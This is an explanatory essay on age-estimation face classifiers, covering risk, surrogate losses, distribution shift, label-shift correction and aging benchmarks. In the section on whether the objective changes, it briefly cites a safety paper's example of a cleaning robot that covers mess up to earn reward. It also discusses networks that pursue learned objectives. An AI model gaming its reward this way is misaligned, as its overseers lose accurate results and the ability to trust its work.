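# Changed Data or a Changed Objective: When a Classifier Should Be Retrained

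## How a face classifier is trained and scored

A classifier is a computer program that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and programs that label medical scans "tumour" or "no tumour". In supervised learning, developers collect cases for which they already know the right answer, and a training procedure adjusts the program's sorting rule until its answers mostly agree with the known ones.

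A classifier that worked well at first can start to fail for several reasons. New cases may no longer resemble the ones it was trained on. The people who run it may want a different answer for the same cases. Or it may never have learned the rule they intended, and early tests didn't reveal this. Retraining, which means either training the old model further or training a new one on updated data, fixes some of these failures but not others. The terms needed to tell them apart can be explained with one invented example, a classifier that decides from a photo of a face whether the person is 18 or over.

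Real systems do nearly the same job. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested age-estimation software on about eleven million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST has kept the test open since, and the August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms.

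### Photos, dates of birth and labels

The input, written x, is the photo, which the program receives as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. The label, written y, is the correct answer for that photo, either "adult" or "not adult". The gold standard is the source of correct answers, here documented dates of birth. The labelling rule, here "adult if 18 or over on the day of the photo", turns an entry in the gold standard into a label. Someone born on 4 June 2008 and photographed on 3 June 2026 gets the label "not adult". A photo taken the next day gets "adult", even though the person looks the same.

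A photo alone does not determine its label. Among all the people whose photos look like a given one, some share will be 18 or over. That share is the probability of the label given the input, P(y | x). For faces near the threshold it is well away from both 0 and 1, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes there. Current software adds more noise. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age-estimation algorithms on daily self-portraits of one artist, where little changed from day to day except hair, clothes and light, and even the steadiest algorithm's error had a standard deviation of about two years.

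The gold standard can also be too coarse for the rule. The records for the arrest photos in NIST's collection include only a year of birth. A person born in 2000 and photographed in 2018 may have been 17 or 18, and more careful training can't determine which.

### Loss, risk and training

A modern face classifier is usually a neural network, which is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In the example, the formula turns the pixels into a probability p that the person is an adult, and the classifier returns "adult" if p is at least 0.5.

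A loss is a number for what the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls "how bad" one prediction is, given the correct label. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Risk is the average loss over a stated population of cases P:

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

Here f is the classifier, and E_P is the average over all pairs of photo and label in P, weighted by how often each pair occurs. With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. The risk depends on P, so the same classifier can have one risk on visa photos of all ages and another on webcam photos of teenagers.

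Nobody can compute R_P(f) exactly, because nobody has every photo in the population with its label. Developers have a sample of n photos, and they work with the average loss over that sample, the empirical risk:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Training is the search for weights that make this average low. Statisticians call it empirical risk minimisation, and it is done in the hope that weights with a low average loss on the sample will also have a low risk in the population.

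Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, trace this search to the Perceptron, an image classifier that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. It read images of 20 by 20 pixels, multiplied each pixel by a coefficient, added up the results and chose one of two classes by the sign of the sum. After each mistake, the machine adjusted its coefficients slightly. Hardt and Recht class this as an example of the stochastic gradient method, which is still used for most training in machine learning. The method takes a small batch of training photos, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch.

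### Cross-entropy in training, accuracy in reports

This method needs a loss that responds to small changes in the weights, and the 0-1 loss almost never does. If an adjustment moves p for a 17-year-old from 0.70 to 0.69, the answer is still "adult" and the loss is still 1. *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation* (2024), a paper on training methods, explains that because the 0-1 loss is discontinuous, developers minimise a smooth substitute, even though their real goal is fewer wrong answers. The usual substitute, or surrogate loss, is cross-entropy, which equals −ln(p) when the correct label is "adult" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "not adult". This loss is close to zero for a confident right answer, larger for a hesitant one, and much larger for a confident wrong one.

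Five invented photos show both losses at work.

| Photo | Age from documents | Correct label | p for "adult" | Answer | 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | adult | 0.95 | adult | 0 | 0.051 |
| B | 24 | adult | 0.80 | adult | 0 | 0.223 |
| C | 18 | adult | 0.60 | adult | 0 | 0.511 |
| D | 17 | not adult | 0.70 | adult | 1 | 1.204 |
| E | 12 | not adult | 0.10 | not adult | 0 | 0.105 |
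| Average | | | | | 0.20 | 0.419 |

Accuracy is 80%, and the average cross-entropy is 0.419. Suppose a round of training lowers p for photo D to 0.55 and leaves p for the other photos unchanged. Average cross-entropy falls to 0.338, but accuracy stays at 80%. Another round lowers p for D to 0.45, which flips the classifier's answer for that photo. Accuracy rises to 100%, and average cross-entropy falls to 0.298. Cross-entropy is a smooth loss, so it improves in both rounds, while accuracy improves only when the answer flips.

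The two measures can also disagree about which classifier is better. A classifier that gives every correct label a probability of 0.51 gets all five photos right, yet its average cross-entropy is 0.673, much worse than the 0.419 of the classifier that got one wrong. Over a whole population, this disagreement is limited. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) sets out the known guarantees: for cross-entropy, the excess error rate (the amount above the lowest attainable) is at most on the order of the square root of the excess cross-entropy. Pushing cross-entropy towards its minimum therefore also forces the error rate towards its minimum, but cutting the excess cross-entropy to a hundredth only cuts the limit on the excess error rate to a tenth. The paper constructs smooth losses with a proportional guarantee instead, and reports a 2.6% gain over cross-entropy on a standard set of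 small images with deliberately corrupted labels.

People report accuracy because it is easy to understand, but it counts all mistakes equally. Passing a 17-year-old is a false positive and turning away an adult is a false negative, and a shop that sells alcohol will not consider them equally bad. Many real systems therefore estimate an age in years and apply a margin. Under the Challenge-25 policy, anyone whose estimated age is below 25 has to prove their age some other way. In the NIST test, dedicated yes/no classifiers did no better than a numeric estimate with a threshold. Widening the margin reduces false positives but makes more adults prove their age. In the August 2025 results for Regula's algorithm, raising the threshold from 22 to 25 cut the share of minors who passed from 2.1% to 0.3%, in an average that counts 17-year-olds most heavily. The share of adults who had to show further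 proof rose from 6.9% to 12.6%. The network's weights were the same at both thresholds. A classifier's objective consists of the labelling rule and the chosen measure of success, which may be accuracy or some weighting of the two errors.

### Test photos and the population they stand for

A network with millions of weights can come close to memorising its training photos, so a low loss on those photos is weak evidence that it will classify new ones correctly. Developers therefore set aside some labelled photos before training, called the test data, and score the finished classifier on them. If they also use the test data to choose between versions of the model, the chosen version's score tends to overstate how well it will perform on new photos, so they usually keep a separate set, the validation data, for making those choices.

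A test score is still an estimate. A classifier that gets 900 out of 1,000 randomly chosen test photos right has a measured accuracy of 90%, plus or minus about two percentage points. A score of 89% on another 1,000 photos a month later is within that margin and does not indicate a problem.

It also describes only the population the test photos came from. For ROC's first algorithm in the NIST test, the Challenge-25 false positive rate was 2.0% among 14-year-olds and 10.3% among 17-year-olds, so the software would look five times safer on a test set of 14-year-olds than on one of 17-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore advise anyone testing a working system to match the mix of ages in the test set to that of the people the system will be used on. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* gives 1.7% as the lowest Challenge-25 false positive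 rate in NIST's edition of 15 May 2026, but doesn't give the ages of the people tested, which makes the figure hard to use.

*Empirical Risk Minimization* (Rossi, 2021) formally states the assumption behind this training and scoring. There is one fixed, unknown distribution over pairs of photo and label, which gives the frequency of each combination. The training pairs are independent draws from this distribution, and the risk is an average over it. For a classifier in use, the assumption must also cover the deployment data, so the photos that arrive at the shop door or the website must come from the same distribution. When they do not, there is a distribution shift, and the test score measures performance on a different population from the one the classifier now serves.

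Holding photos out at random doesn't check this last part, since the test photos share the peculiarities of the collection they came from. *Environment and Distribution Shift* mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face filled the picture, because the training set had none. In NIST's figures for people aged 18 to 24, Jumio's algorithm was off by an average of 3.4 years on photos from immigration offices, which have fixed lighting and plain backgrounds, and by 5.6 years on webcam photos from border crossings. But Idemia's first algorithm was off by about the same amount on both (2.6 and 2.5 years), so a change of camera need not hurt every model.

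An unchanging test set is useful for measuring how much software has improved. NIST reran its 2014 evaluation on the same visa photos a decade later, and the best average error had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. Because the photos were the same, the improvement came from the software.

### Weights stay fixed after release

An ordinary classifier's weights stay fixed after training ends. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a cat detector inside a cat door, which the maker installs in a customer's home and never updates. Using the classifier does not change it, so the same photo still gets the same probability after a million customers. Some systems do learn continuously from correct answers as they arrive, but someone has to build them that way and supply the answers.

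Developers submit software to the NIST test as a library with static, read-only model files, and NIST lists a revised model in its results as a separate algorithm. It accepts a new submission from a developer at most once every four months. Yoti's three versions, from September 2023, September 2024 and July 2025, had Challenge-25 false positive rates of 11.0%, 7.2% and 6.7% among 17-year-olds. Dermalog's rate on the same measure rose from 13.4% for its first version to 15.2% for its second. NIST tests the software as a black box, so its results do not show what either company changed.

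Fixed weights make a drop in accuracy easier to diagnose. If a deployed classifier's measured accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, and nobody has changed the model, the cause is in the incoming photos, the people they show, or the labels now used to score its answers.

### Classification and verification

Face classification assigns one photo to a category. Face verification checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photo. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, a set of slides on the NIST tests, sums up verification as "same person or not?" and age estimation as "how old? old enough?". The terms are easy to confuse because the NIST documents use "age verification" to mean a yes/no answer about age from a single face, which is classification as defined here.

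Some of the evidence on how changed data affects face systems comes from verification, which fits much of the same framework. The input is a pair of photos, the label is "same" or "different", and the gold standard is a record of who is in each picture. The formula for risk is unchanged. The training data differ, since age estimation uses photos with known ages and recognition uses pairs of photos with identity labels. A verification system should give the same answer when a face has aged ten years, whereas the 18-or-over classifier is useless unless its answer changes with age. A finding that verification gets worse as the photos on file grow old is good evidence that changed data can harm a model with fixed weights, but poor evidence of how much harm to expect in a classifier that estimates age.

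## In what sense the objective stays the same when the data change

Suppose a shop uses the 18-or-over classifier at its self-service tills. In March the staff draw 1,000 customer photos at random, look up the dates of birth, and find that the classifier got 950 right. In April the shop installs cheaper cameras, and the classifier gets 860 right on a new sample of 1,000 photos. Its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 86%, far more than chance would explain, although its weights haven't changed.

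The objective stays the same in the sense that neither the labelling rule nor the measure of success has changed. The rule uses only a person's date of birth and the date of the photo, so a new camera doesn't alter it. New customers don't alter it either, since a 17-year-old gets the label "not adult" however many teenagers the shop serves. The measure is the share of right answers, which the staff calculate the same way in both months. The fall from 95% to 86% therefore means that the classifier now does worse by the standard it already had. If the shop had raised the age limit to 21 in between, the April figure would be accuracy at a different task, and calling the difference a fall would be misleading.

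Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made much the same distinction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sorts machine learning accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong formal objective, and the system does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Their example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so covers the mess up. In other cases the formal objective is correct, and the trouble comes from training data that are too few or badly chosen. They put distribution shift in this second group, with the example of a robot that learned to clean offices and is dangerous on a factory floor. Their phrase about infinite data also gives the shop a test. If the shop would be content with a classifier trained perfectly on unlimited, correctly labelled photos from the new cameras, its objective was fine and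 the data were the problem.

The argument does not cover every distribution shift, because redefining the labels also produces one. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which the animal photos stay the same but every "cat" now counts as a "dog". This changes the labelling rule, and therefore the objective. The probability of a label for a given input can also change while the rule stays the same. For example, if teenagers start wearing make-up that makes them look older, a given face becomes less likely to belong to an adult. The argument therefore needs a premise about why the data changed, such as "new cameras" or "new customers".

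### Four things people call the objective

Much of the disagreement about whether "the objective" has changed comes from using one word for four things.

| What "objective" may refer to | In the example | After the new cameras arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' purpose | Keep alcohol from minors without troubling adults | Unchanged |
| The labelling rule and the measure | "Adult if 18 or over on the day of the photo", scored by accuracy | Unchanged |
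| The training loss | Cross-entropy, averaged over the training photos | Unchanged; if someone retrains, the same formula over other photos |
| The rule the network has learned | The function from pixels to answers that the weights compute | Unchanged, but it agrees with the labelling rule less often |

A classifier can follow its labelling rule and still fail its purpose, even when the data have not changed. If a 17-year-old buying wine holds a picture of her older brother up to the camera, the classifier answers "adult", which is correct for the face in the photo, and she gets the wine. Amodei and colleagues allow for this mismatch when they describe the designer's task as "perhaps informally specified". The training loss has no further role once the shop has installed the classifier.

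The learned rule is an objective only in a loose sense, as when someone says a network "is looking for wrinkles". It may have differed from the labelling rule from the start, if something else in the training photos happened to predict age.

A shift in the deployment data does not change any of the four. In the formula for risk, the new cameras change the population P, while the classifier f and the loss stay the same. Accuracy falls because the learned rule and the labelling rule give different labels more often on the new photos.

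### A new population gives a new function to minimise

A mathematician might object that the objective does change, because in optimisation the objective is the function being minimised. Here that function is the risk, which depends on the weights and is an average over a population. Replacing the March population P with the April population Q gives a different function, R_Q, which may reach its minimum at different weights.

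In a variant of the example, the cameras stay the same but the customers change. The classifier is right about 78% of customers aged 15 to 21 and 98% of everyone else. In March the younger group makes up 15% of customers, and accuracy is 0.15 × 78% + 0.85 × 98% = 95%. In April a college opens next door, the younger group grows to 60% of customers, and accuracy falls to 0.60 × 78% + 0.40 × 98% = 86%. Accuracy falls only because the mix of customers has changed. The classifier is exactly as good with each group as it was in March, and every photo would get the same loss.

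An identity in *Environment and Distribution Shift* makes the relation exact. As long as the probability of each label given the photo stays the same, the new risk is the old average with a weight on each photo:

R_Q(f) = E_P[β(x) × loss(f(x), y)]

The weight β(x) is the frequency of photo x in April divided by its frequency in March. For customers aged 15 to 21 it is 0.60/0.15 = 4, and for the others it is 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47. With these weights, the March error rates of 22% and 2% average to the April error rate of 14%.

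The identity supports the objection more than it first appears to. Suppose no college had opened, but the shop had decided that a mistake about someone aged 15 to 21 matters 8.5 times as much as any other mistake (8.5 is the ratio of the two weights). The training procedure would optimize the same function, up to a constant factor, so nobody can tell from the formula alone whether the population or the shop's priorities changed.

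The best reply is that the difference lies outside the formula. The college changed who shops there, whereas the new priorities came from someone's decision about what matters. The people who run the classifier need to keep these apart because they can learn about their customers from new photos, but not how bad it is to sell wine to a 17-year-old. If "objective" means the risk itself, then the objective has changed. Here it means the shop's standing aim of making few errors on whatever photos the tills take, which requires a low R_P in March and a low R_Q in April.

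This reply doesn't apply when the population is part of what was promised. If a supplier agrees by contract to 95% accuracy on visa photos, accuracy on till photos is irrelevant to whether the supplier has met the contract.

### A classifier with frozen weights pursues nothing

Another objection comes from AI safety research on what it takes for a system to have a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. A person searched through possible designs and picked one that worked. The age classifier is like the cap in that its training procedure did the searching and the network is the result.

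*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that leads to the same conclusion. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose an electrician miswires the till, so that the answer "adult" locks the drinks cabinet and "not adult" opens it. The frozen network would keep giving the same answers for the same faces. The staff would notice and respond, so by this definition they are the agents and the network is not. This leaves the question of how a classifier with no aims can do worse at "the same objective".

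The objective can stay the same when the data change because it belongs to the people who score the classifier. A bottle cap that fits one brand of bottle and leaks on another does its job worse on the second brand, by the same standard, even though the cap never attempted anything. The argument about the shop likewise doesn't assume that the classifier attempts anything.

The objection does rule out describing the classifier as still trying to tell adults from minors but hindered by the new cameras. Something that was trying might adjust after a few weeks, whereas a model with frozen weights will still make the same mistakes in December.

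*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* also considers a different kind of system, a neural network that searches through possible plans according to an objective learned in training. Such a network would literally have an objective, and it could keep searching even with fixed weights. There is little reason to suspect that a classifier that turns one photo into one probability does this.

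### A fixed test set cannot register the change

The phrase "fixed accuracy measure" is ambiguous, and one reading makes the story about the shop impossible. If the phrase means accuracy on a fixed set of test photos with stored labels, a frozen classifier gives the same answers to the same 1,000 photos every month and always scores 950, even if the tills send only blurred pictures.

So the measure has to be a fixed rule that the staff apply to new photos. Only then can accuracy in use fall while the standard stays the same. This takes more work, since somebody has to look up new dates of birth every time, which is partly why people rely on old test sets. Research on image recognition shows how much accuracy on an old test set can differ from accuracy on new images.

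The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". For years, researchers compared models by their accuracy on the same 50,000 validation photos. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photos from a similar upload period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw grids of 48 candidates for one class and ticked those that belonged. A photo's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. For the main version, the team chose ten photos per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original photos, and removed wrong labels by hand. They did something similar for CIFAR-10,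 a set of small images in ten classes, which two graduate students labelled.

Every model they tested did worse on the new photos, though its score on the old test set was unchanged. The losses were 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a drop equal to about five years of progress by the team's estimate.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two error rates into three parts:

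L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the old and new test photos, and L_D and L_D′ are the risks in the two populations that those photos represent. The team's leading explanation for the gap in error rates was the middle bracket, a difference between the populations. The last bracket is sampling error, which is about one point with 10,000 photos. The bracket (L_S − L_D) measures how far researchers had tuned their models to the old test photos. Many people had expected this tuning to explain the gap, because the field had reused the same photos for almost a decade. If it did, the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have gained least on the new photos, but the opposite happened. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet photos went with 1.1 points on the new ones.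 The team conceded that tuning might still account for a similar loss of accuracy in all the models.

The same pool of candidates was also used to build two easier test sets, again with correct labels. On photos with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original figure, compared with 11.8 points below for the matched set. On the ten photos selected most often in each class, it was 2.1 points above the original figure. Average accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points depending on which correctly labelled photos from the same website were used.

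### What later work made of the drop

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a flaw in the matching. About ten workers had judged each photo, which gives only a rough estimate of its selection frequency. The original ImageNet photos had already been filtered and the Flickr candidates had not, so a high estimate was more likely to be due to chance for a candidate than for an original photo. The paper compares this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which then look the same as two-headed coins. When 40 workers judged each photo, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new ones. After the team corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

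That changes the lesson of the ImageNet experiment. The models did worse because the new photos were harder, not because they failed on photos just like the old ones. The experiment is still a useful example here, because harder photos are a change in the data, and testing on the old set could not have revealed it.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) identify a problem with the measure in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. Many photos show several objects, but the standard score counts only one stored label as correct. A model that answers "desk" for a photo of a desk with a computer mouse on it may get no credit. Across 315 models, the drop was roughly 6 to 14 points on the standard score. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point.

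By their count, about 48% of the new photos have more than one valid label, against 16% of the originals. But different teams labelled the two sets, and an earlier study that labelled a sample from each found 34% and 30%. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect how thoroughly the annotators looked for additional labels. Even after allowing for the number of labels, a difference between the test sets remains.

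ImageNet is a less clear case than the shop because it has nothing like a date of birth to settle the correct label. Its gold standard is the labels crowd workers chose, and Recht and colleagues note that many classes have no exact definition. When a second group of workers labels a second batch of photos, nobody can be certain that they are applying the same rule as the first group.

### How test sets age

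The rebuilt ImageNet deliberately kept to the original period, so it can't measure the effect of time. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) tested that effect in *TiC-CLIP*, using timestamped data from the web. One model they tested was OpenAI's CLIP, which matches pictures to text and whose training data end in 2020. It looked slightly more robust than newer models of the same kind on standard test sets. But it was about 8% less accurate than those models at matching pictures and captions from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was wider where the captions mentioned COVID-19.

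When the task was to sort dated photos into ImageNet's classes, the loss was only about 1% overall but about 4% for motor vehicles. There was no comparable gap on pictures from Flickr. An old test set may therefore work well for goldfish and badly for cars, and its score doesn't show which classes are affected.

Stored labels can also be wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Another 2026 audit, *Hard or Mislabeled?*, estimates that 37% to 58% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection screened for pictures that a model got wrong. Such a screen also catches pictures where the model was right and the label was wrong. When Volkov and colleagues tested models against corrected labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2 points for conventionally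 trained ImageNet models and by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. The photos and the models had not changed, so a model's score on a fixed set of photos can still change when the labels are revised.

Correct labels can also become wrong over time. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular sets of factual questions for language models. One set, from 2023, still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. Among questions whose answers change over time, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers, depending on the set, no longer matched the facts in July 2025. The current facts came from an automated search that was right about 90% of the time, so the true shares are uncertain. A set's age alone doesn't predict its share of outdated answers, since the sets with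 the highest and lowest shares both date from 2019.

In these question sets, the rule "give the answer that is true now" never changed, but the stored labels became out of date. The age classifier's labelling rule avoids this problem because it uses the person's age on the day of the photo. A test photo taken in 2016 of someone who was 17 that day still has the right label in 2026. Only fresh photos can show whether it still resembles the photos that will be taken at the tills.

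## Three ways the data can change, and what each does to the best classifier

Photos from the tills can come to differ from the training photos in several ways. Some leave the best possible classifier as it was. Others make "adult" the wrong answer for a face that used to get it rightly. Statisticians tell these cases apart by splitting the joint distribution of photos and labels into factors. If P is the population that the training photos came from, the frequency of photo x together with label y is

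P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how common the photo is, and P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the photo. In the other split, P(y) is the share of customers in each class, and P(x | y) describes how members of that class look in photos. The deployment population Q can be split in the same ways, and the kinds of shift differ in which factors change between P and Q.

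| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of photos | The probability of each label given the photo | A lamp fails, and more photos come out dim |
| Label shift | The proportions of the classes | The photos typical of each class | Fewer minors visit, but those who do look like the ones who came before |
| Concept drift | The probability of a label given the photo | Possibly nothing | Minors take up make-up that makes them look older |

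Real events seldom fit one row exactly. The broken lamp causes a pure covariate shift only if adults and minors are equally likely to pay under it. If it hangs over the till beside the sweets, dim photos will now show minors more often, so the probability of "adult" given a dim photo will fall.

The definitions also overlap. When minors become rarer, any given face becomes more likely to belong to an adult, so label shift changes P(y | x) and is technically a form of concept drift. The separate name is useful because under label shift, unlike other kinds of concept drift, the shop can calculate the new probabilities from the old ones and the new proportions of minors and adults.

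*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) repeats a rule of thumb for choosing between the first two rows. Covariate shift fits problems where the input causes the label, and label shift fits those where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Age causes wrinkles, so label shift is the natural assumption to start with when the shop's customers change. If some unobserved factor affects both input and label, neither assumption holds exactly.

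### Covariate shift and limited models

Under covariate shift, the ideal classifier doesn't change. The risk in deployment is a sum over photos:

R_Q(f) = Σ_x Q(x) × E[loss(f(x), y) | x]

The expected loss for one photo depends on the answer and on P(y | x), which hasn't changed. A classifier that could choose its answer for each photo separately would minimize risk by always giving the answer with the lower expected loss. Q(x) determines how much each photo counts in the total risk, but not which answer is better. If the measure is accuracy, the better answer is "adult" whenever at least half the people with such photos are adults.

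Real models can't choose separately, because the same weights produce the answers for all photos. Suppose a crude model scores how lined the skin looks and answers "adult" above a single cut-off. Dim light hides lines, so a cut-off of 5 works best for bright photos and 3 for dim ones. These are invented error rates:

| Model | Bright photos | Dim photos | All photos, 10% dim | All photos, 80% dim |
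|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 5 | 4% | 30% | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Cut-off 3 | 20% | 6% | 18.6% | 8.8% |
| Cut-off chosen by brightness | 4% | 6% | 4.2% | 5.6% |

While the lamp works and 10% of photos are dim, the best single cut-off is 5. After the lamp fails, the best cut-off is 3, although the right answer for each photo stays the same. The model that takes brightness into account needs no change. Its error rate still rises from 4.2% to 5.6% because dim photos are harder to classify, and retraining would not lower it.

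*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the general result for models fitted by maximum likelihood, which for a classifier means minimising cross-entropy. If the model cannot express the true relation between input and label, training should weight each case by the ratio of its input's frequency in the target population to that input's frequency in the sample. If it can, equal weights are best. Both results are for large samples. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two, and the paper gives a criterion for choosing them.

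Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3* that the mix of inputs doesn't change the best classifier if the model can represent the true probabilities. If 40% of the photos of some kind show an adult, their average cross-entropy is 0.673 when the model gives them a 0.4 probability of showing an adult, 0.693 when it gives 0.5, and 0.754 when it gives 0.6. The true probability gives the lowest average for every kind of photo, so a model with the right probability for every photo has the lowest cross-entropy on any mix of them, bright or dim.

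In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) argue against ignoring the shift and relying on a model complex enough to express the truth. When data is limited, such a model varies a great deal from one sample to the next, so developers have to settle for one of moderate complexity. They usually choose it by its score on held-out training data, but that score is biased after a covariate shift because the held-out data has the old mix of inputs. Developers therefore need the weights to choose the model, even if not to fit it.

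The reply is sound, but it concerns limited data. A network with millions of weights, trained on a very large and varied collection of photos, is closer to the case where the mix hardly matters, while a small network trained on a few thousand photos is closer to the single cut-off.

### Weighting the old photos

The identity that related the shop's March and April risks takes two steps to derive. Start from the definition of the risk in deployment:

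R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x) × Q(y | x) × loss(f(x), y)

= Σ Q(x) × P(y | x) × loss(f(x), y)

= Σ P(x) × P(y | x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × loss(f(x), y)

The second line holds because covariate shift leaves the probability of each label unchanged. The third multiplies and divides by P(x), which turns the sum into an average over the training population with a weight β(x) = Q(x) / P(x) on each photo. Developers can therefore train for the new population with the old labelled photos, by minimising

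(1/n) × [β(x₁) × loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + β(xₙ) × loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This is importance weighting. It requires new photos but no new dates of birth, since labels play no part in β.

β has to be estimated, because no two photos are identical and so it can't be calculated by counting. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends training a second classifier to tell old photos from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If this classifier gives a training photo a 0.8 probability of being new, the estimate of β for that photo is the odds, 0.8/0.2 = 4. If it cannot tell the two sets apart, every weight is close to 1. Sugiyama and colleagues instead choose the weights that make the old inputs resemble the new ones as closely as possible. Both approaches avoid estimating Q(x) and P(x) separately, which is very hard for inputs with as many dimensions as a photo.

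The method gets worse as the new photos become rarer in the old collection. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training photos were dim and that 80% of the new ones are. Each dim photo gets a weight of 0.80/0.001 = 800. The 10,000 weighted photos are then only about as informative as 16 unweighted ones, by a standard formula for effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). One dim photo with a wrong date of birth could noticeably change the result. Developers often cap the weights, which makes the result more stable but no longer exactly right for the new population. Lipton and colleagues remark that developers may prefer the bias of unweighted training to so much variance.

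If no training photo was dim, the method fails. For dim photos, P(x) is then zero while Q(x) is not, so the weight would have to be infinite, and there is no photo to apply it to. The old data don't show what dim photos of adults look like, so the network's answers for them depend on how it extrapolates.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up in roughly this position. It was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy men was hard to get, so the company used samples from university students as its healthy cases. A classifier could easily separate the two groups, but they differed in much besides the disease, including age, diet and hormone levels. If the healthy samples include no older men, reweighting the samples cannot correct for their absence. The textbook's writers, some of whom advised the company, thought conventional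 methods were unlikely to correct the problem.

### Label shift and the corrected probability

Suppose the developers trained the age classifier on equal numbers of adults and minors, and a wine shop now uses it where 90% of customers are adults. Adults in the shop look like the adults in the training photos, and minors in the shop look like the minors in the photos. The classifier assigns one customer's photo a 0.4 probability of "adult" and labels it "not adult". That label is the best choice for the training population but the wrong choice for the shop.

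Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' theorem. In the training population,

P(x | y) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(y)

and the same equation holds in deployment with Q in place of P. Under label shift P(x | y) and Q(x | y) are equal, so the two right-hand sides are equal too, which gives

Q(y | x) = [P(x) / Q(x)] × [Q(y) / P(y)] × P(y | x)

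The factor P(x) / Q(x) is unknown, but it is the same for "adult" and "not adult", and it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. What remains is a rule for the odds:

new odds of "adult" = old odds × [Q(adult) / P(adult)] ÷ [Q(not adult) / P(not adult)]

For the customer in the wine shop, the old odds of being an adult are 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The share of adults has gone from 0.5 to 0.9, a ratio of 1.8, and the share of minors from 0.5 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.2. The odds therefore grow by a factor of 1.8/0.2 = 9, from 2/3 to 6. Odds of 6 mean a probability of 6/7, or 0.857, so the answer becomes "adult" even though the labelling rule and the photo are the same as before.

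Counting people gives the same result. Suppose the training data has 500 adults and 500 minors, and 20 of the adults (4%) and 30 of the minors (6%) have photos like this one. Then 40% of the people with such photos are adults. Among 1,000 customers of the wine shop, 900 are adults and 100 are minors, so the same rates give 36 adults and 6 minors with such photos. That means 36 of the 42 customers who look like this are adults.

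The shop doesn't have to change the network's weights. A corrected probability of at least 0.5 corresponds to an original probability of at least 0.1, so lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 has the same effect as correcting the probability for every photo. The lower threshold gives the highest accuracy, but it lets through more of the few minors who come in. A shop that considers this much worse than turning away an adult should still use the corrected probabilities, since they are the right ones for its customers, but with a threshold above 0.5.

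Often nobody knows the new class proportions. Saerens and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled cases with a method called expectation-maximisation. It takes the training proportions as its first guess, uses that guess to correct the probability for every new case, and averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess. It repeats the correction and averaging until the guess settles.

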